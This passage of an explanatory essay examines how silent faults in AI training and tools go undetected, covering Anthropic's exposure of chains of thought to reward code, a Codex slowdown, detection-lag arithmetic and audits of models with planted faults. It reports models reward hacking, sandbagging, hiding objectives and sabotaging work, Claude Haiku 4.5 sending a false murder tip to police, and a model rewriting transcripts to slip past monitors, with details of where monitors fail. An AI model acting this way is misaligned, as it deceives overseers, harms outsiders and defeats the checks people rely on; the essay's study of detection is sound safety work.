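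Another approach would be to compare the affected kinds of task with an unaffected kind, such as programming. A reader of Redwood's essay wondered about a similar comparison. A large difference would be informative, but finding none wouldn't settle much, because habits can spread beyond the tasks where training rewarded them, as the goblin habit did in OpenAI's models.

Even if Claude's reasoning were less informative than it should be, the accidental exposure might not be the cause. Some early training examples for Mythos Preview came from older models, whose lineage goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic had also selected some of those examples using filters that had access to the chain of thought. The essay's author guesses that accidental exposure isn't the main cause of any such loss in Claude, and thinks a more likely cause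 is that Claude sometimes reasons in its visible answer, so training that shapes its answers also shapes its reasoning.

This fault may therefore not have been a regression. Anthropic knows that its training didn't run as intended, but not whether this changed how the models behaved.

### A slowdown without an error message

The Codex fault did damage, and some users noticed it as slowness. OpenAI merged the security change that caused it into Codex's command-line tool on 30 September 2025, a day before the first affected version came out.

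The new routine ran at startup, before the main part of the program and most of its logging. It deleted environment variables, which are settings that a program passes to the programs it launches. One of them was LD_LIBRARY_PATH, which Linux programs use to find shared libraries. Codex deleted only its own copy, but any program it then launched, such as a calculation in Python, inherited the reduced settings.

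The calculation could still finish and give the right answer, but slowly. johnzfitch, the outside developer who diagnosed the fault, estimates that programs that could no longer use the graphics chip ran 100 to 300 times slower. In its notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI confirmed slowdowns of more than tenfold, which is a safer figure for the fault's general severity.

Several things made the cause hard to see. A user who checked the variable in an ordinary command window would find it set correctly, because only the copy inside Codex was empty. People whose programs found their libraries another way were unaffected. Codex's own developers could also miss the problem, because the routine ran only in release builds, the versions meant for the public, and not in developers' debug builds. The code that OpenAI later removed in *fix: remove existing process hardening from Codex CLI* (2026) shows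 this restriction.

OpenAI's investigation in October 2025 didn't find the fault, although users had told Tibo's team that tasks were taking too long. The team's measurements of response times showed no clear slowdown, probably because they covered OpenAI's servers, while the slow programs ran on users' own computers.

People had also worked on the routine without recognising the problem. In November, a contributor adapted it to two more operating systems and included the deletion of variables. In early December, an OpenAI engineer fixed a crash in the same routine, caused by certain unusual characters in a variable. The crash stopped the program and printed an error that the engineer could trace. The routine was designed to delete variables, so a reader of the code had no reason to think this was a bug without knowing how it affected other programs.

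Somebody reported the slowdown before johnzfitch did. Michael Bolin, who wrote the fix, cited two issues in OpenAI's GitHub repository for Codex: number 8945, which johnzfitch opened on 8 January 2026, and number 8472. GitHub numbers issues and code changes in a single sequence. The file history in *Agent IDE*, a project based on Codex, includes change number 8486 from 23 December, so somebody must have opened issue 8472 by then, at most 83 days after the faulty release and at least 16 days before the diagnosis. The missing variables had therefore come up before johnzfitch connected them to the change of 30 September, though an open issue doesn't prove that OpenAI had recognised the fault.

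OpenAI took about a day to fix the fault once it had the diagnosis. The copy of Bolin's fix in *Agent IDE* is timestamped 21:19 Pacific on 8 January, which was 9 January in UTC, so the fix can appear to have come either on the same day as the report or on the next. Bolin removed the routine from the command-line tool but kept it in a separate component that passes requests to OpenAI. He noted that OpenAI had added the routine as a sensible precaution, not in response to a known security problem. Users received the fix when they installed version 0.80.0.

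This fault falls between subtle and silent because users could notice that something was slow but could not tell why from the output. A direct check of the variables inside Codex revealed the cause. An outsider could make that check because Codex's code is public and the tool runs on the user's machine. Nobody outside Anthropic could have inspected the inputs to its reward code, so the exposure of chains of thought to that code could go unnoticed until the company looked.

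A company may keep records of a fault and still not read them promptly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) illustrates this with actions on real websites, though no update had caused them. In one such case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The authorities criticised the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

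## How long could a silent fault last, and what would find it?

The longest regressions in the public record lasted for months, but they are not a sound basis for estimating how long a silent fault would last. All of them had a symptom that a person could eventually notice, such as a run of goblins or a calculation that took ten times too long, and their length depended partly on how many people recognised the symptom and complained. A silent fault produces no complaints, so how long it goes undetected depends on how often somebody checks for it and whether the check can find it.

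A silent fault can last indefinitely if nobody checks for it. It may still end by accident if the developer replaces the faulty code for some other reason, in which case nobody will ever know it existed.

### Hidden failures in machines

Maintenance engineers have dealt with silent faults for decades. They call a failure hidden if it happens without the operating crew noticing. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report for the US Department of Defense, reduced scheduled maintenance to four kinds of task: inspecting a part for signs that it is about to fail, reworking it before it reaches a certain age, discarding it before that age, and inspecting it for a hidden failure.

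A smoke alarm with a flat battery is a household example. Nothing in the house changes when the battery dies, so the owner finds out either by pressing the test button or by having a fire. Being more observant doesn't help. The owner has to press the button on a schedule, and the only questions are how often to press it and whether the button tests the part that matters. (On some alarms it might sound the horn without testing the smoke sensor.)

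The error that exposed Claude's chains of thought to reward code was a similar failure, because researchers use that reasoning partly to detect problems.

### How the lag depends on the check

Suppose a developer checks for a fault every *T* days, and each check has an independent probability *s* of finding it. If the fault begins at a random moment between two checks, the next check comes *T*/2 days later on average. It takes 1/*s* checks on average to find the fault, and every check after the first adds *T* days. The expected detection lag is therefore

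T/2 + (1/s − 1) × T = T(1/s − 1/2)

| Chance that one check finds the fault (*s*) | Expected lag with checks every 30 days | Expected lag with checks every 7 days | Chance that 12 checks all miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 days | 3.5 days | 0 |
| 0.5 | 45 days | 10.5 days | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 285 days | 66.5 days | 28% |
| 0.01 | About 8 years | About 2 years | 89% |
| 0 | Never found | Never found | 100% |

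Checking twice as often halves the lag. Doubling *s* cuts it slightly more, from 285 days to 135 when *s* starts at 0.1. But if *s* is zero, the checks will never find the fault, however often the developer runs them.

The formula also assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the fault, which is often false. Suppose a monthly check always finds half of all possible faults and never finds the other half. Its average *s* is 0.5, so the formula gives a lag of 45 days. But the developer would find half of the faults after 15 days on average and never find the rest.

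For example, OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation of Codex missed the deleted settings. Repeating it every month on the same machines would probably have missed them each time, but testing on different machines might have revealed the fault on the first attempt.

### How many training episodes should an auditor read?

Reading randomly chosen training episodes is one way to get fresh chances of finding a fault. The chance of reading at least one affected episode is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the share of episodes affected and *n* is the number read.

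| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 10% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

The top and bottom rows match the two errors that exposed Claude's reasoning during training, though 0.01% is only an upper limit for the smaller one. A sample of 100 episodes would almost certainly have included the larger error but not the smaller one.

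An auditor who can guess where a fault is needs to check far fewer episodes. The smaller error occurred mostly near the end of training. If it had affected 0.01% of all episodes, all in the last 1% of the run, it would have affected 1% of the episodes there. Checking about 300 episodes from that stretch would have been enough.

The chance of finding a fault also depends on how the auditor draws the sample. Suppose 8% of training environments have the fault, and the auditor saves time by picking ten environments at random and reading ten episodes from each. The auditor still reads 100 episodes, but the chance of including a faulty environment is only 57%, because the sample covers just ten environments.

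A reviewer who drew an affected episode could still have missed the fault, because the transcript would have looked normal. To spot the exposure, the reviewer would have had to open the exact text that the reward code received and know that the model's reasoning shouldn't be there. A reviewer who didn't know this would have passed about eight affected episodes in a sample of 100 and 80 in a sample of 1,000.

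The *s* in the formula is therefore the chance of drawing an affected episode multiplied by the chance of recognising it, and a larger sample raises only the chance of drawing one. If one reviewer in ten knew the rule and a different reviewer did the audit each month, *s* would be about 0.1 however many episodes each of them read, and the expected lag would be 285 days. Adding a sentence that states the rule to the reviewers' instructions could reduce the lag to about 15 days.

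### How many known problems do monitors catch?

Developers can estimate *s* by running a check on known problems and measuring the share it catches, called its recall. In one such test, Anthropic's training monitors caught about 90% of reward hacks, or ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. The monitors also reliably caught datasets that had previously made models misbehave in unrelated situations.

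With *s* at 0.9 and monthly checks, the formula gives a lag of about 18 days. But that figure would be misleading, because the monitors missed the other hacks for reasons that would apply again the next time:

- They mistook an attempt to use a tool in an unsupported way for mere inefficiency.
- They didn't reliably catch models that did only the part of a task that would count towards the score.
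- A model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it, and the monitors didn't reliably object either.
- The model's instructions had described one hack as acceptable, so the monitors didn't flag it.

The 90% is closer to the share of hack types the monitors can recognise than to an equal chance of catching each hack.

Recall also depends on the test material. A separate Anthropic monitor reads Claude's reasoning when staff use the model. It flagged 96% of conversations that Anthropic had selected from a sabotage test for their stealthiness, but only 72% of reasoning texts that a model had written while playing a misaligned character. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a conversation gives the monitor several chances to flag something, while each reasoning text was a single reply. The monitor sometimes missed texts in which the character considered a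 harmful action and then decided against it.

Recall is much harder to measure on problems that nobody planted, because somebody has to find out what the check missed. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested how often AI models cheat on programming problems, for example by writing the expected answers into the code. The researchers read every solution that any of their detectors had flagged and assumed that the rest were honest. They could therefore count the false alarms, but could only set a minimum for the amount of cheating.

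Somebody therefore has to read material that no detector flagged. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, and chose a substantial minority of them at random or in other ways that didn't depend on a model's scores. They saw few important misses. This is useful evidence, but its strength depends heavily on how many random transcripts they read, which Anthropic hasn't published.

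Suppose a monitor correctly flags 1,000 bad episodes in a set of a million episodes, and a researcher reads 500 of the unflagged ones and finds nothing wrong. As many as 0.6% of the unflagged episodes could still be bad, since at that rate a sample of 500 would contain no bad episodes about 5% of the time. The monitor would then have missed about 6,000 bad episodes, and its recall would be only 14%.

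### Blind audits of models with planted faults

A monitor usually checks for kinds of behaviour its designers have thought of. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested a more open-ended search in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, then to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

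According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams identified the model's hidden objective, and all three had access to its weights and training data. The fourth team failed. It could only send the model prompts and read its replies, much as a customer could. This one failure may have been due to the people on the team rather than their limited access, but later work suggests that access mattered.

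People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first round. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes how Anthropic replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start over as often as researchers like. An agent working alone solved the original game 13% of the time. Tools for inspecting the model's internal workings and for searching its training data were key to solving it.

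Agents often became fixed on an early theory, so the researchers ran many of them in parallel and combined their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%. If their chances of success had been independent, just four agents would have had a 43% chance of producing at least one correct answer. Extra attempts therefore helped less than independence would imply, either because the agents tended to make the same mistakes or because the system that combined their findings didn't always recognise the right one.

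#### Changing the tool or repeating the audit

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary replies, while others were narrow, such as giving only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

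The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it used only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool. With this tool, a second model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

A new kind of check can be more useful than repeating an old one. For example, the model was sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific legislation.

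| What the agent could use | Successful audits out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 1 |
| Chat and sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features | 8 |
| Chat and activation oracles, which describe that activity in words | 14 |
| Chat and many varied openings that the model has to use for its replies | 15 |

If one attempt in 16 succeeds on average, an auditor would need 47 independent attempts for a 95% chance of finding the behaviour. With the last tool, two attempts would give a better than 95% chance.

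That model was in the group that was easiest to audit, which had been trained on documents describing the behaviour. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for this group, compared with 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Nine of the 12 additional tools made the agent less successful on those harder models, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer that had tested its tools only on the easiest group would have greatly overestimated *s*.

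#### Finding the evidence and missing the fault

Some of the audits failed even though the agent had the evidence it needed. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoders showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

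Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a similar failure on a larger scale in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, without teaching them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor tested the models with about 700 scenarios and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

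The researcher got all five right. The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had almost always scored and summarised the individual acts of sabotage correctly, but its overall summary left them out and they hardly changed the averages. If ten transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 for bad behaviour and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.04. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

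The harmless models also behaved worse than the versions of Claude that customers use, which made the task harder. Treutlein and colleagues note that comparing the saboteurs' averages with those of a normal production model would have exposed all three.

#### What the audits missed

Anthropic has run four such exercises on its auditing process, and the audit failed in the most recent one. The model inserted bugs into code only after working through several sessions that shared one memory file, and the audit never created those conditions. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use did detect the harmful behaviour, and its training monitors flagged the data that had produced it. The three methods examined different things, so one could find what another had missed.

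In an earlier test, Anthropic's automated auditor found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had given to models through their instructions. One of the three it missed was a quiet lack of effort on research, which is easy to confuse with ordinary weakness. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators tried to tell models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, from honest ones. In the main game, the honest models had odd behaviours of their own as distractions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to the models' outputs alone wasn't enough. An unintended regression that makes a model slightly less capable would pose much the same difficulty.

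### Do planted faults resemble unknown ones?

Researchers often plant faults because they can't collect enough real ones. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), naturally produced transcripts contained few clear violations, so the researchers altered tasks and prompts to create more. They used these added violations to develop their detectors but excluded them from the reported results. Excluding them was sensible, because a detector tuned on artificial faults will probably look better on artificial faults than on real ones.

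Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal activity, whereas an accidental fault may be more diffuse. Their agent also had ten guesses and knew there was a fault to find, while an auditor of a real model may spend weeks looking for one that doesn't exist.

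Silent faults are also easier to find when they are familiar. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, asked an AI agent to create benchmarks, including one based on real programming errors that quietly make a training run worse without stopping it. An automated reviewer objected to two tasks in one draft because they used textbook bugs that the tested models had probably memorised. One model had scored full marks on them. Familiarity would probably help less with an unknown fault, because it is less likely to be in textbooks.

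Planted faults can be harder to find than software bugs in one respect, because they can be deliberately concealed. Marks and colleagues, for example, trained their model to conceal its objective. Anthropic tested the effect of deliberate concealment by asking Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reward hacks so that its training monitors would be less likely to notice the hacks. A single rewrite didn't bring any of them below the threshold for a severe problem. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of them below the threshold. An accidental regression wouldn't be concealed in this way, so the result matters more for models that deceive on purpose.

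The estimated number of remaining faults can depend greatly on how easy real faults are to find compared with planted ones, which the test doesn't measure. Suppose a developer plants 20 faults and a check finds 18 of them, along with nine real ones. If the check is as likely to find a real fault as a planted one, there were about ten real faults and about one remains. If it is half as likely, there were about 20 and about 11 remain.

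The small sample adds more uncertainty. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor identified all three saboteur models, but an auditor that catches only 37% of such models would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

The most serious difference between these audits and the exposure of Claude's reasoning is the kind of fault. In the audits, researchers planted a behaviour in a model, and the auditors looked for it mainly by studying the model. The exposure was an error in the software that trained the models. Even an auditor who noticed a change in Claude's reasoning couldn't have told from the finished model whether reward code had read it. A high success rate in these audits is therefore little evidence that anyone would find a similar error. The most relevant test would be to plant a training environment that exposes the reasoning among the normal ones and see whether anyone reports it before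 training starts.

### What could each remedy find?

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a stated rule | Any violation of the rule, with or without a symptom | Violations of rules that nobody has written down |
| Planting faults | How well another check works | Real faults, unless the other check finds them |
| Auditing at random | Faults that nobody predicted, if the reviewer recognises them | Rare faults and faults that look normal |
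| Testing each change alone | Which change caused a measurable difference | Interactions between changes, and effects that nobody measures |
| Delaying the rollout | Faults whose symptoms take time to appear | Faults without symptoms |

The strongest remedy for a fault like the exposure is to test an invariant, which is a rule that something should stay the same when other things change. Here, the score for a piece of work should stay the same when only the model's reasoning changes. To test this, an engineer can take a finished attempt, replace the reasoning with something quite different, and score the work again.

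If the scorer is ordinary code, any difference in score reveals the fault. A preference model may give slightly different scores each time, so the tester has to compare many pairs. If its scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the exposed reasoning lowers them by 0.04, as in the invented example of the expense receipts, the tester would need about 100 pairs to detect the difference reliably.

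An even simpler test is to put a unique string of characters in the reasoning and search for it in everything the scorer receives. This would reveal an exposure even if the scorer ignored the reasoning, and it requires no judgement about the quality of the work. A developer could run the test on every environment before training, so it wouldn't matter that the faulty ones produced only 8% of the episodes. It could still miss an exposure that happens only in unusual circumstances, such as when an episode runs out of time and the software handles its text differently.

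Somebody has to think of the rule first, though. Codex deleted users' settings on purpose, as a security measure, so an engineer might well have written a test to confirm that they were gone. A broader rule, that a program should run about as fast inside Codex as outside it, would have caught the slowdown even if nobody suspected the settings.

Random audits are useful because nobody has to predict the fault. They work best when the reviewer reads what each part of the system received and has a short list of what should and shouldn't be there. A reviewer who reads only the conversation can judge how the model behaved but not how the training software treated it.

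Testing each change alone helps mainly with diagnosis. When several changes go out together, the benefits of some can mask the harm from another. But changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as OpenAI believes happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Testing ten changes individually takes ten tests, but those changes form 45 pairs and more than 1,000 combinations in all. For changes to training, each test may require another training run. If these tests use the same evaluations that missed the fault before, they will probably miss it again.

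Delaying a rollout, or releasing an update to a few users first, gives slow symptoms time to appear while fewer people are exposed to them. Anthropic promised gradual releases and waiting periods after problems with Claude Code that users would eventually have noticed. A silent fault, however, would produce normal-looking results throughout a four-week wait. The delay would postpone the harm, but it might also give the developer unjustified confidence in the update.

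If a developer runs a weekly check during a four-week delay, and each check has an independent 50% chance of finding the fault, the chance of finding it before the full release is 94%. At 10% per check, the chance is 34%. For a fault in training, however, even a successful check comes late, because the model has already learned from the faulty episodes. The developer would have to repeat part of the training or release the model without knowing what the fault had changed.
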